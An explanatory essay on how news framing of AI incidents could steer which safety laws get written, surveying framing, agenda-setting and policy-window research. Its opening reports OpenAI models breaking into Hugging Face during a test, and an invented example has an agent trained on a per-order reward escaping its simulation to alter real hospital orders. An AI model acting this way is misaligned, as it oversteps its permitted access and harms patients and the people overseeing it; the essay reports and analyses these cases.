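# How media framing of AI incidents steers which safety regulations get written

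## What is a news frame, and how can it reach the text of a law?

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) called a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where software developers share AI models and data, "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI's own models had carried it out during a test. By September, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* had traced the same break-in to "misaligned strategies". Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. The two labels are compatible, but they suggest different laws. The obvious laws for a cyber incident concern computer security and intrusion detection, while those for misalignment concern how companies train and test their models.

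Most legislators, like most voters, learn of an AI incident (an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, though legal definitions differ) from the news or from people who have read it. This raises a worry, much older than AI, that reporters' descriptions of an event steer the choice of rules, and that a description that blames the wrong cause leads to a misdirected rule. A misdirected rule is one that would not have prevented or reduced the event it answers, or that leaves the main cause untouched. Communication scholars and political scientists have built most of the tools for examining this worry. These tools are good for working out how a headline could influence a statute, but weaker for showing that it did.

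### What a frame contains

The usual starting point is a short article by a communication scholar at Northwestern University. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, complained that researchers across several disciplines used the word casually and left its meaning to tacit understanding. Entman's own definition rests on selection and salience. To frame an event is to pick out some aspects of it and make them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience, and a full frame has four functions:

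1. It defines the problem: what somebody or something is doing, and at what cost.
2. It identifies the cause.
3. It passes a moral judgement on whoever or whatever is responsible.
4. It recommends a remedy.

A news frame is a way of describing an event that selects its problem, its cause, who is to blame and what remedy fits. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news about foreign affairs, which presented a civil war abroad as a problem, communist rebels as its source, their atheistic aggression as the moral fault, and American support for the other side as the remedy. An article need not contain all four parts, and a single sentence can contain several.

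A frame's omissions matter as much as its contents. According to Entman, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war. Political leaders had tacitly agreed not to argue for a negotiated settlement, so journalists did not treat it as newsworthy. Few people therefore came to favour it, and leaders felt no pressure to discuss it. Reporters covered plenty of disagreement over the two remedies, which readers could easily have mistaken for a full debate.

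Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because readers bring their own ideas and may overlook a heavily stressed point or focus on a buried one. De Vreese's *News framing* divides the process into frame-building, in which frames emerge, and frame-setting, in which they interact with the audience's existing dispositions. A study of newspapers alone covers at most frame-building.

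### Whose fault it was

Policy scholars have given the diagnosis of causes more attention than the other three functions, largely because of the political scientist Deborah Stone. In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when people come to see it as something people caused and could change. Political opponents therefore fight over the cause. Stone sorted their causal stories by whether the action behind the harm was purposeful or unguided, and whether anyone intended the result.

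- *Accident*: unguided action, unintended result. This is the territory of weather, luck and fate. Nobody is to blame, and government's job is relief.
- *Intent*: purposeful action, intended result. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives the case of cigarette makers who went on selling after they had evidence of harm.
- *Neglect*: purposeful action, unintended result. Stone's own term is "inadvertent" cause, and it takes in carelessness and omission as well as the side effects of well-meant policies.
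- *Mechanical cause*: unguided action, intended result. Here a person's will operates through a device or a routine, something "designed, programmed, or trained by humans to produce certain consequences".

One event can usually support more than one of these. In 2018 Hawaii's emergency service sent residents a false warning of an incoming missile. *Developing Causal Stories* recounts that the direct cause was human error, but officials blamed the delay in correcting the warning on a flaw in the alert system. Better training for operators would address the error, while better software would address the flaw. *Establishing Causality*, a chapter of the same textbook, compares a remedy that misses the underlying cause to a band-aid on a broken arm.

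AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions, fit Stone's scheme awkwardly. The mechanical story fails even though it looks right because people trained the agents. A mechanical cause produces what its designers wanted, and misalignment by definition does not. Writers who stress that nobody wanted the result move towards a story of neglect, which blames the developer, while those who credit the agent with a purpose move towards a story of intent, which blames a machine that courts cannot fine.

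### One incident, three reports

In an invented case, a software company called Marlow is testing an AI agent on a simulated backlog of medicine orders. The agent gets out of the simulation and into the live ordering system of a real hospital chain, where it changes 4,000 orders, and patients at two hospitals wait an extra day for their medicines. The chain had known for months that its system had a weak point. Marlow had trained the agent with a reward for every order it cleared, no matter how it did so. Marlow had also put off a safety review to keep to a launch date, and it told the hospitals nothing for nine days.

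Three newspapers cover the story, and none of them prints an error.

> **AI intruder alters 4,000 hospital orders.** An AI agent gained unauthorised access to a hospital chain's records last week through a weakness the chain had known about for months. Security staff have since closed the gap and are checking what else the intruder reached.

> **AI trained to clear orders would not stop at the test.** An AI agent meant to practise on simulated orders went after real ones. Its training had rewarded it for every order it cleared, and nobody had tested whether it would stay within the exercise.

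> **Software firm kept quiet for nine days about hospital disruption.** Marlow postponed a safety review to protect a launch date. When its product then delayed patients' medicines, managers did not tell the hospitals for nine days.

The first report uses the security-breach frame, the second the alignment-failure frame and the third the company-conduct frame. Each frame performs Entman's four functions differently.

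| Frame | Problem | Cause | Blame | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security breach | Unauthorised access | Weak defences | The intruder, and whoever left the gap open | Stronger defences, a duty to notify victims |
| Alignment failure | A model using means nobody intended | Its training and testing | The developer's engineering | Rules on training, testing and release decisions |
| Company conduct | A careless, secretive developer | Commercial haste | Marlow's managers | Liability and penalties |

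Suppose a parliament reads only the first paper and orders hospitals to repair known weaknesses and report intrusions. That would have stopped this agent at this hospital, but the next agent with the same training will meet a different system with a different weakness. A parliament that reads only the second paper might regulate training and leave hospitals open to human intruders. Alignment failure is probably the deeper diagnosis in this case because of how Marlow was trained, but that won't be true of every AI incident.

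### Attention and description

The agenda is the list of problems that officials are attending to at a given time, and agenda-setting is the process that puts a problem on it. The list is short because officials can attend to only so much at once. Signé (2026) starts from that limit in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, and adds that some problems reach the agenda but never lead to an adopted policy.

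Agenda-setting determines which problem gets attention, and framing determines what people think the problem is. All three papers could put Marlow on the front page for a week and give "AI in hospitals" the same place on the agenda, yet their readers could want three different laws. Researchers can measure attention by counting stories, but they have to read the stories to measure the frame. Evidence that heavy coverage moves governments to act therefore does not by itself show that the wording of the coverage shaped what they did.

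The effect of a frame is hard to separate from the effect of the amount of coverage, since some frames attract more coverage than others. "AI intruder" makes a better headline than anything about the rewards in a training run. A security-breach frame might come before a law simply because it put the story on more front pages, and a different frame with as much coverage might have had the same effect.

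### From the event to the statute

For a frame to shape a law, influence has to pass through five links, from the event to a description of it, then to the attention of the public and of elites (legislators, officials and their advisers), then to a policy venue, a policy instrument and finally a legal text. If each link held 70% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in six. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why proving one link does not prove the rest. Campbell (2002), reviewing research on ideas and policy-making, concluded that scholars needed to explain much more precisely how ideas affect policy. Examining each link separately is one way to do that.

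Reporters rarely witness an AI incident, so their description depends on what the developer, the victim and outside researchers tell them. To study this first link, a researcher needs an account of the event that does not come from the press, such as a technical investigation, to see what the coverage left out. The researcher also needs the dates of company statements, to see who supplied the wording, and must read the coverage closely. Entman objected to studies that count positive and negative terms as if all were equally important, and wanted researchers to look for salient clusters of messages.

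Thomas Birkland's work on disasters helps explain the next link, from description to attention. A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the agenda. Birkland, a political scientist who studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), added further conditions: such events are uncommon, the harm (or the prospect of worse harm) falls on a particular place or community, and officials and the public learn of it at about the same time, so insiders get no head start. Groups that want new rules then publicise the event, while groups that like the existing ones play it down or describe it as narrowly as they can. Because an event's effect depends so much on this contest, Birkland wrote of "potential" focusing events. An AI incident can easily fail the condition that officials and the public learn of it together,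 as when Marlow had nine days to choose its words.

Evidence for this link has to cover both the public and elites. For the public, it comes from polls that repeat the same question before and after, or from experiments in which people read different accounts of one event. For elites, it comes from hearings, parliamentary questions and speeches, which can show whether speakers adopted the newspapers' diagnosis or arrived with their own.

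A policy venue is an institution with authority over a problem, such as a committee, ministry, agency or court. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones tied venues closely to an issue's public image, so that a different institution can claim a problem when people's idea of it changes. The Marlow case belongs to a cybersecurity agency if it is described as a breach, but to a consumer regulator or the courts if it is described as misconduct. Records of which committee received a bill and which ministry led the drafting would show where the problem went. The order of events also needs checking, because an agency that already has the file will describe the incident in its own vocabulary and reporters will quote it, in which case the venue produced the frame.

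The fourth link leads to the policy instrument, the kind of rule chosen, such as a reporting duty, a technical standard, a licence, liability or a criminal offence. Institutions tend to choose instruments they already operate. They also tend to choose what is ready, and the best-known account of this is John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the American federal government. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, present Kingdon's theory as one about ambiguity, the existence of more than one way to think about the same problem. Kingdon described three parallel streams: problems competing for attention, policy ideas that specialists develop inside and outside government, and politics, which includes elections and the national mood. A policy window is a brief opportunity to join the three. Policy entrepreneurs, who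 have already put time and money into a favoured solution, join them by showing that it answers the problem of the day.

On this account the remedy often exists before the event. An official who has wanted licences for AI developers for five years will see a careless company in Marlow, while an agency that has already drafted a notification bill will see an intrusion. Each picks the frame to suit the remedy, which reverses the direction of influence that the chain assumes. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) observe that many policy windows open but most close before anyone can use them, because attention moves to something else. Someone with a text ready therefore has a large advantage over someone who has only a better diagnosis.

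To show that the way an event was described affected the resulting regulation, a researcher would want a list of the options officials considered and dropped, with their reasons. A comparison of two countries where the same event was described differently would be even better evidence.

Kingdon's theory gives less help with the last link. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg point out in *Alive and Kicking at 40* that Kingdon explained how issues reach the agenda but not what happens afterwards. Later scholars have added a second round of joining, in which ministers and other political leaders assemble a majority through concessions, package deals and manipulation. A frame that has lasted until then can be lost at this stage, or it can survive in something as small as a definition. A duty to report "unauthorised access" and a duty to report "a model acting outside its instructions" are the same instrument,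 but they cover different incidents. If Marlow's agent had wrecked the orders inside a system it had permission to use, only the second duty would have applied. The evidence to look for is therefore in the definitions and triggers of successive drafts and amendments.

It is unclear how far to trust the theory behind this chain. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, counts Kingdon's approach among the biggest successes of policy scholarship but says it rests on "shaky foundations". Zohlnhöfer and Herweg are more optimistic, pointing to shared definitions and testable hypotheses, but they acknowledge that the great majority of applications are case studies. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that explicitly applied the framework. About two thirds concerned health, governance or the environment, and technology policy was part of a miscellaneous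 remainder. Case studies can show that a policy window opened and that somebody used it, but they are much less suited to showing what would have happened if the headlines had been different.

### What else could explain the law

Suppose newspapers describe an incident as a breach, and a year later the government passes a breach law. Three explanations other than media framing predict the same sequence.

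The event itself may explain both the coverage and the law. It may really have been mostly a breach, and reporters and officials may have treated it as one for that reason. The law would then have read the same even if officials had seen no news coverage. To rule this out, researchers need similar incidents that the press described differently, or a single incident whose coverage differed between countries, and then laws that differ to match. An incident whose accepted cause changed after the first reports also helps, because if the law follows the first description despite the later facts, those facts are unlikely to explain it.

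Kingdon's theory suggests that a law's text may come from a plan that predates the incident rather than from framing. If the bill was already written and on course for adoption, the incident gave its sponsors little more than a talking point. Researchers can largely settle this by comparing drafts from before the event with the text that passed. Even if the two match, the way the incident was described may have decided which of several existing plans was taken up. The case against framing is strongest where there was only one plan and it was already advancing toward adoption.

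Organised interests are the hardest of the three to exclude. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", because it shows which actors or interests competed to dominate the text. In Entman's view, the ordinary rules of objectivity often let the most skilful media manipulators impose their frame on the news. A developer with good lawyers and a good press office may shape both the coverage and the bill, which will then agree although neither caused the other. Or the developer may have used the coverage to get its bill, in which case the frame did influence the law, on the developer's behalf. Lobbying records and consultation responses help to tell these two cases apart. The most telling evidence would come from cases where the press dropped an interest's preferred description while the interest went on lobbying as before, because the final text would then have to follow one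 or the other.

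## Does news coverage change what governments do?

The way reporters describe an event can influence a law only if governments respond to news coverage. Ministers often act on issues in the news, but that doesn't show that the coverage caused them to act. An earthquake that kills thousands gets more airtime than one that kills ten, and it would get more foreign aid even if no reporter covered it. Officials also tip off reporters about problems they already intend to tackle. In both cases, coverage and government action rise together even if the coverage has no effect.

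To avoid this problem, a researcher needs something that changes the amount of coverage but is unrelated to how serious the event was or what officials already wanted to do. Two economists used the Olympic Games for this.

### Two storms in India

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a student shot and wounded six classmates at a high school near Atlanta. The Columbine massacre had happened a month before, and the American television networks covered the Atlanta shooting heavily. They did not mention the storm, and the US government sent its victims no relief. About a year earlier, a storm of nearly the same size (250 dead, 40,000 affected) had hit India when there was less other news. The networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster, which released American aid.

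*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) uses records of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. For each disaster, the study notes whether the main American networks mentioned it on the evening news and whether the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first US agency on the scene, sent relief. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and the office sent relief to about one in five.

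Disasters that made the news were 29 percentage points more likely to get relief. The gap fell to between 13 and 16 points after controlling for the numbers killed and affected, and the rest could reflect severity that those two numbers miss, or officials influencing what the press covered. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin found that influential politicians had spoken out on Somalia before television took it up, although people often cite the 1992 American intervention there as a case of television pictures driving foreign policy.

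The Olympics help because they change the news without changing the disasters. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Foreign disasters do not follow the Olympic calendar. Storms and floods have seasons, and so do the Games, so Eisensee and Strömberg allowed for the month and year of each disaster, along with its country and type.
2. Disasters that coincide with the Games should therefore be about as bad as the rest. The casualty figures bear this out, with no significant link between the timing of the Games and the numbers killed or affected.
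3. The Games use up airtime. The evening news on ABC, CBS and NBC lasted half an hour, and on an average Olympic day the networks ran 3.6 stories about the Games. Some disasters that would have made the news in another year drop out.
4. If officials responded only to need, the Games would make no difference to relief. If they also respond to the news, relief should fall along with coverage.

Both fell.

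| | Chance of news coverage | Chance of US relief |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster strikes during the Olympics | down 5 points | down 6 points |
| Top three news items run 2.4 minutes longer | down 4 points | down 3 points |

The second row uses a broader measure called news pressure, which is the time evening bulletins give their top three items, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. On 3 October 1995, when a jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder, the top three items took up sixteen and a half minutes, and NBC reported nothing else that night.

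Dividing the fall in relief by the fall in coverage gives the effect of coverage on relief. Using news pressure alone, the estimate is that a news report raised the chance of relief by 74 points. Using the Olympics alone, it is 110 points, which is impossible because a probability can't rise by more than 100. Only 448 of the disasters fell close enough to an Olympics to count, so chance could easily account for the excess. Newspapers may also have given disasters less space during the Games, in which case the estimate wrongly attributes their influence to television. Using both measures together, Eisensee and Strömberg estimated the effect at about 68 points, but the margin of error is so wide that anything from roughly 20 points to near certainty fits the data.

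The 68-point effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news when little else is happening. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief regardless of coverage, and many small disasters would have received none. Across all disasters, the average effect is probably no more than 16 points. If AI incidents work the same way, coverage should matter most for those that leave officials undecided.

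The argument's one weak step is its assumption that the Games reduce relief only through the news. Officials could also be busy with the diplomacy around the Games, for instance. When the study removed the four most politically charged summer Games (1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984), the fall in relief was just as large. The same objection applies more strongly to news pressure, because a war or scandal that dominates the news also occupies officials. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore dropped the third of observations in each year with the heaviest news. The estimated effect of coverage on relief hardly changed, although some of the underlying estimates lost statistical significance in the smaller sample. It is also hard to explain why an ambassador would declare more disasters when there is little other news unless news coverage influenced the decision.

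Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) estimate that a disaster during the Olympics needs three times as many casualties as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of American relief. Coverage also favours some disasters over others. A food shortage must kill nearly 39,000 times as many people as a volcanic eruption to have the same chance of being reported, and an African disaster must kill about 45 times as many as a European one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) examined 135 million articles published since 2016 by 466 news sources and found that foreign coverage still leans towards earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures. A hiring program that wrongly rejects applicants for years does gradual harm, like a drought, so it may have to do far more damage before anyone reports it than an AI agent that breaks into a hospital's systems, which is more like an earthquake.

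Declaring a disaster is also one of the easier decisions a government makes. An ambassador can do it, and for almost the whole period studied, a declaration let the embassy spend at most $25,000 at first, with larger sums decided later. Eisensee and Strömberg expect similar mechanisms in domestic policy, but accept that the media may have more influence over foreign policy, where people have little direct information. They also could not tell why coverage had an effect. Viewers may have lobbied their representatives, or politicians may have wanted good publicity or taken a news report as a sign that the public cared.

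*Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, by Snyder and Strömberg, provides some evidence from American domestic politics. The local press covers a member of Congress less when the borders of the member's district match newspaper markets poorly, and redrawing the borders changes the match. Snyder and Strömberg used these differences to study the effects of coverage, and found that it affected what voters knew, what politicians did and policy.

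### Choosing the week by lot

*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (King, Schneer and White, 2017) reports a deliberate experiment, unlike the accidental one the Olympics provided. It took nearly five years of negotiation with news outlets that normally compete with each other. Forty-eight American outlets, most of them small, helped, including 33 in the main experiment.

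For each run of the experiment, a group of two to five outlets chose a subject within one of 11 policy areas, such as immigration, climate or water, and prepared articles on it. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news and randomly chose one for publication. In the other week, the outlets carried on as usual. Because the choice was random, neither public interest nor a politician's plans could have determined which week the articles came out. The researchers completed 35 runs between October 2014 and March 2016, and any consistent difference between the two weeks across those runs must come from the articles.

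Twitter posts about the policy area rose by 19.4%, or about 4,400 posts, on the first day, and the effect had faded to roughly nothing by the sixth. The study's best-known figure, a 62.7% increase, is easy to misread because it compares the whole week's extra posts (13,166) with an average day's volume. Compared with the whole week's volume, the increase was 10.4%, still a lot for about three articles in small publications. Democrats and Republicans reacted by similar amounts, as did men and women.

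The balance of opinion in those posts also moved 2.3 percentage points in the ideological direction of the articles. This is the experiment's most direct evidence on the effect of an article's content, but it is still indirect, because the researchers randomised the date of publication and left the slant to the journalists. To isolate the effect of slant, they would have needed to publish a second version of the same story that blamed somebody else.

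The design also ruled out breaking news, which is how most AI incidents reach the public, because the outlets had to be able to hold their articles until the chosen week. As a hint of what bigger stories might do, King and colleagues cited a New York Times report on fracking and drinking water that came just before a one-day jump of more than 300% in discussion of water quality. That was a single case they had picked out, with no randomisation. The experiment measured only what people posted on Twitter. King and colleagues argue that public expression on this scale has a powerful effect on officials, which may well be right, but they did not test it.

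### Newsworthy patients

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, studied how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves new medicines. In Harvard Gazette's *Prying the lid off the FDA* (2002), he said the agency works slowly to avoid visible mistakes but cannot give every drug the same attention, so "the better organized and more newsworthy patients tend to get quicker results". Asthma puts more Americans in hospital than arthritis and kills more of them, yet the FDA took longer to approve asthma drugs. Carpenter attributed this to people with asthma tending to be poorer and younger, with less political influence. Medical need also mattered. An article he published that July showed that the FDA approved drugs faster for diseases that involve more time in hospital.

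The best source on the size of the press effect is a follow-up working paper, *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004). It starts from 766 new drugs that companies submitted between 1979 and 2000, but its analysis of press coverage uses far fewer because figures on deaths and prevalence are hard to find for many diseases. The paper counts the Washington Post stories, excluding obituaries, that mentioned each disease in the years up to the drug's submission. An increase of 289 stories (one standard deviation) was associated with a review 8.7 months shorter, about a third of the roughly 25-month average for approved drugs. This association held after adjusting for how common and how deadly the disease was and for the strength of its patient organisations. Television coverage showed a weaker link.

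This evidence is weaker than the evidence on disaster relief, because no outside event like the Olympics shifted the coverage. The count of stories stops at submission, so a quick approval cannot have caused them, but something else may have caused both. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that coverage "both reflects the political organization of a patient group" and adds to its influence. They also suspect that large drug companies may create front organisations for patients, which press the FDA and generate news stories, though they had too little data to check. In that case, an organised interest would have produced both the headlines and the decision. The 8.7 months is therefore better read as a correlation, and the true effect of the press may be much smaller.

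The history of AIDS drugs suggests how quickly political pressure can fade. Campaigners got AIDS onto the front pages in the 1980s, and the FDA approved the first effective drug, AZT, in 1987. Fundraising and political pressure then fell away. Later AIDS drugs were arguably better, but until at least 1992 the FDA took longer to approve them.

### Speeches move more easily than statutes

Disaster relief and drug reviews are narrow cases. In *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006) compared 19 studies on the broader question of whether the media change politicians' priorities. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. They argued that the results conflict mainly because the studies covered different outlets, issues, political institutions and periods.

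Some outlets influence politicians more than others, because politicians don't read or fear them all equally and because outlets copy one another. One of the 19 studies found that the New York Times influenced Congress only indirectly, through ABC's television news. Coverage should have more influence when people cannot observe a problem for themselves, when the problem is too new for politicians to have a settled position, and when one institution is clearly responsible for it. Coverage that defines a problem clearly and points towards a solution should also have more effect than tentative coverage. Walgrave and Van Aelst borrowed much of this from research on the general public, so these are hypotheses more than findings. AI incidents fit some of the conditions well because they are new and mostly invisible to outsiders, but they fit others badly because several agencies usually share responsibility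 for AI and the cause of an incident is often in dispute.

All 19 studies cover routine politics rather than election campaigns, so the tally is a poor guide to how a government would react to an AI incident a month before a vote.

For the study of regulation, the most important difference between the studies is what they counted as a political response. Every study that found a strong effect had measured something symbolic, such as the subjects of a president's speeches and press briefings. Politicians make many of those statements to get into the news, so it is not surprising that the statements follow news coverage. Researchers who looked at legislation or spending found much less, and one study of budgets found no link with coverage. *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda* counts more than thirty further studies between 2005 and 2015, and according to *One concept, many interpretations*,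 scholars in Europe and the United States have since examined the conditions that Walgrave and Van Aelst proposed.

News coverage can affect American disaster relief, even though relief involves actual spending, because one official can declare a disaster within days of a news report. Budgets and statutes need votes, negotiations and often a new agency to carry them out, so the story has usually left the news by the time a parliament finishes. An AI regulation is much more like a statute than a disaster declaration.

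### Who supplies the story

One of the sceptical studies in that comparison concerned safety laws. Jack Walker found in 1977 that New York Times coverage of three such laws followed the US Senate's work on them rather than leading it. John Kingdon, who based his theory of policy windows on interviews with Washington insiders, likewise concluded that the press mostly reports what government is already doing.

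Lance Bennett, a political scientist, coined the term "indexing" for reporters' tendency to match the range of views in the news to the range of views among officials. According to van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, indexing and similar theories stress how heavily journalists depend on a small number of official sources. Entman's Gulf War example, in which the option of a negotiated settlement was missing, fits this pattern. If indexing holds for AI, the headlines about an incident and the law that follows may match only because the same officials influenced both.

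Officials may supply the material for news coverage, but journalists choose what to use and tend to favour conflict. *Journalists' Incentives and Media Coverage of Elite Foreign Policy Evaluations* compares politicians' comments that American evening news programmes used with those they left out. The programmes heavily over-represented criticism of the president from the president's own party and under-represented support.

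Studies that test whether the media influence politicians and whether politicians influence the media usually find both, but their results differ on which influence is stronger. Van Aelst cites two in which the media mostly led the politicians and two in which the politicians mostly led the media. Politicians also try to anticipate coverage when they design proposals. A minister who expects hostile headlines may soften a bill before any journalist has seen it, and comparing the law before and after the coverage would miss that change. Coverage can also affect politicians without persuading the public. Researchers studying Israel's parliament found that members' belief in the media's power over the public affected what they did in parliament, whether or not the belief was correct.

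The Olympics design avoids the problem of officials steering the press, but only for the amount of coverage. Relief fell when reports went missing, and the result would be the same if officials had dictated every word of the remaining reports. Eisensee and Strömberg found news stories by searching for a country's name together with a type of disaster, so their count ignored how the stories described the event. The decisions in these studies also had no wording for a description to influence. The ambassador either declares a disaster or does not, and the FDA approves the drug this year or next year under the same statute. Coverage can move public attention and emergency money, and probably affects how fast a regulator acts, but these studies do not show that it decides what a rule requires.

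## Do people who read different accounts of one event want different rules?

The studies of disaster relief and drug approval counted news reports but could not vary their contents, as survey experiments can. In these experiments, a researcher writes two accounts of one event, randomly assigns each participant to read one, and then asks everyone the same questions. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the accounts caused the difference.

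The most famous experiment of this type did not use a news story. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to choose between two programmes for fighting an imagined disease outbreak that would kill 600 Americans if nobody acted. One group read descriptions of the programmes in terms of lives saved, and another in terms of deaths.

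| Description | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | One-in-three chance of saving all 600, otherwise none: 28% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | One-in-three chance that nobody dies, otherwise all 600 do: 78% |

Saving 200 people out of 600 means that 400 die, so both groups faced the same choice. Yet support for the certain option fell by 50 points when it was described as 400 deaths. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss matters less than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain then seems better than a one-in-three chance of saving 600, while the certain death of 400 seems worse than a two-in-three chance of losing 600. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university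 faculty and physicians, so expertise does not protect people much from this effect.

The disease problem is an example of equivalence framing, in which only the wording changes. News stories rarely differ in this way. The three reports about Marlow are examples of emphasis framing, in which each account selects different facts. A student who switches programmes because "saved" became "die" is being inconsistent, but a reader who learns that Marlow said nothing for nine days, and then wants companies penalised for such silences, is responding sensibly to something the other readers never learned. Thomas Leeper and Rune Slothuus argued in a 2015 working paper that information does more than emphasis to change opinions. The distinction matters less than it might seem for the question of misdirected rules, because someone who reasons well from a third of the facts can still support the wrong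 rule.

### Single cases and trends

Shanto Iyengar's *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991) divides television news into episodic stories, which follow one case, and thematic stories, which describe a trend or its background. FrameWorks Institute's *Episodic vs. Thematic Stories* (2017) illustrates the difference with two newspaper articles on American health care. One is about Reuben Robinson, a 22-year-old from New Jersey whose family had no insurance when he was a child and took him to the emergency room when he was seriously ill. The other is about a plan to repair New Hampshire's health system, where fewer people had insurance and premiums were rising fast.

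Iyengar ran experiments on subjects including crime, poverty and unemployment. As Springer and Harwood (2023) summarise them, people who saw thematic stories held society responsible, citing failed government programmes, the political climate or the economy, while people who saw episodic stories about poverty were more likely to blame the poor. Most television news is episodic, and Iyengar (1996), in *Framing Responsibility for Political Issues*, concluded that it leads viewers to blame private individuals for national problems and overlook what political leaders did or failed to do.

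Reading different accounts of an event does not always lead people to want different responses. Simmons (2019) gave people one of two accounts of a police shooting. The episodic account stressed the officer's excellent record, and the thematic account stressed the racial gap between the police department and the community. The episodic account should have produced less blame and milder punishments, but the evidence for any framing effect was inconclusive. Respondents' race and ideology significantly affected whom they blamed and how severely they wanted to punish. One short article may change little when people already have strong loyalties on a subject.

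A single event can also shift blame in news coverage from individuals to lawmakers. Jashinsky, Magnusson and colleagues (2017), in *Media Agenda Setting Regarding Gun Violence before and after a Mass Shooting*, coded national news items from before and after the 2012 Sandy Hook shooting. The share that held individuals responsible for gun violence fell from 63% to 32%, and the share that held lawmakers responsible rose from 30% to 66%.

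All three Marlow reports are episodic. A thematic report might have counted how many AI agents left their test environments that year, and at how many companies. Iyengar's results suggest that its readers would look more to government and less to one culprit. The results are a poor guide to whom readers of the episodic reports would blame, because poverty stories have one obvious individual to blame, while Marlow has the managers, the engineers, the hospital's security staff and the agent.

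### One shooting, two proposals

An experiment on gun policy comes closer to the question of which rules people want. McGinty, Webster and Barry (2013), in *Effects of News Media Messages About Mass Shootings*, surveyed 1,797 American adults from a nationally representative panel in May and June 2012, some weeks before the cinema shooting in Aurora, Colorado. They divided the panel at random into four groups:

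- 456 people read nothing.
- 467 read one paragraph about a mass shooting by a man with a history of serious mental illness, who used a gun with a large-capacity magazine.
- 438 read that paragraph and a second one, in which a campaigner wanted to keep guns away from "dangerous people" and backed a bill to enter people with serious mental illness in the background-check system that gun dealers use.
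- 436 read the shooting paragraph and a version of the second one in which the campaigner wanted "dangerous guns" off the streets and backed a ban on large-capacity magazines.

Everyone then said whether they supported each policy. The study gives odds ratios for the groups that read a story, and the percentages below are calculated from those ratios.

| Group | Support background checks for serious mental illness | Support magazine ban |
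|---|---|---|
| No story | 71% | 48% |
| Shooting only | 79% | 57% |
| Shooting and "dangerous people" | 76% | 62% |
| Shooting and "dangerous guns" | 78% | 69% |

The shooting paragraph alone raised support for both the magazine ban and the background checks by about eight or nine points. Adding the "dangerous people" paragraph made no significant difference to either. Adding the "dangerous guns" paragraph raised support for the magazine ban by a further 12 points, but support for the background checks did not change. Readers shown one remedy did not turn against the other, which is a problem for any theory in which each frame raises support for its own law and lowers support for the rest, at least when people can support every policy.

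The "dangerous people" paragraph may have failed to raise support for the background checks because support was already high. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo noted in Side Effects Public Media (2015) that more than 70% of people who had read nothing already supported the checks. A frame probably has more influence over a proposal that divides people than over one that most already like.

The popular proposal also had the weaker case. McGinty and colleagues note that most people with serious mental illness are not violent, and that there is little evidence that such restrictions identify the few who are likely to become violent. All three stories also made readers less willing to work with or live near a person with serious mental illness. Misdirected rules seem to usually arise this way, when a true story about one man makes a whole group look like the cause.

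McGinty's data supplement splits the sample by question order. Among the 913 people who answered the policy questions first, the shooting paragraph strongly raised support for both policies. Among the 884 who first answered three questions about mental illness, it had no significant effect on either. Those questions may have made everyone think about mental illness, including the control group, or the story's effect may have been too small to last through three questions. Only the effect of the "dangerous guns" paragraph on support for the magazine ban appeared in both halves. It was also the strongest result when the researchers used the full five-point scale of answers instead of yes or no. The one sturdy finding is therefore that naming and arguing for a remedy raises support for it when opinion is divided. The "dangerous guns" paragraph also explained what a large-capacity magazine does,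 so some of the 12 points may come from learning that fact.

Every story in the experiment blamed the same man and described the same gun, so the experiment did not test the effect of blaming different causes. Brutger and Guisinger (2021) address that question in *Framing Layoffs*. News reports blame factory closures on foreign competition, costly government policies, changing markets or outside shocks such as Covid-19, and Brutger and Guisinger argue that the choice of explanation alters whom the public holds responsible and which policies it prefers. As in the Marlow case, one event has several possible culprits.

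### What happens when people hear the other side

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) gives the best overall estimate, pooling 138 framing experiments on political subjects. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions, but the effects were small in more realistic studies, where people met competing frames. Effects on behaviour were negligible. Someone who reads that a company was careless may well tell a survey that companies should pay for the harm, but there is little reason to expect that person to write to a legislator.

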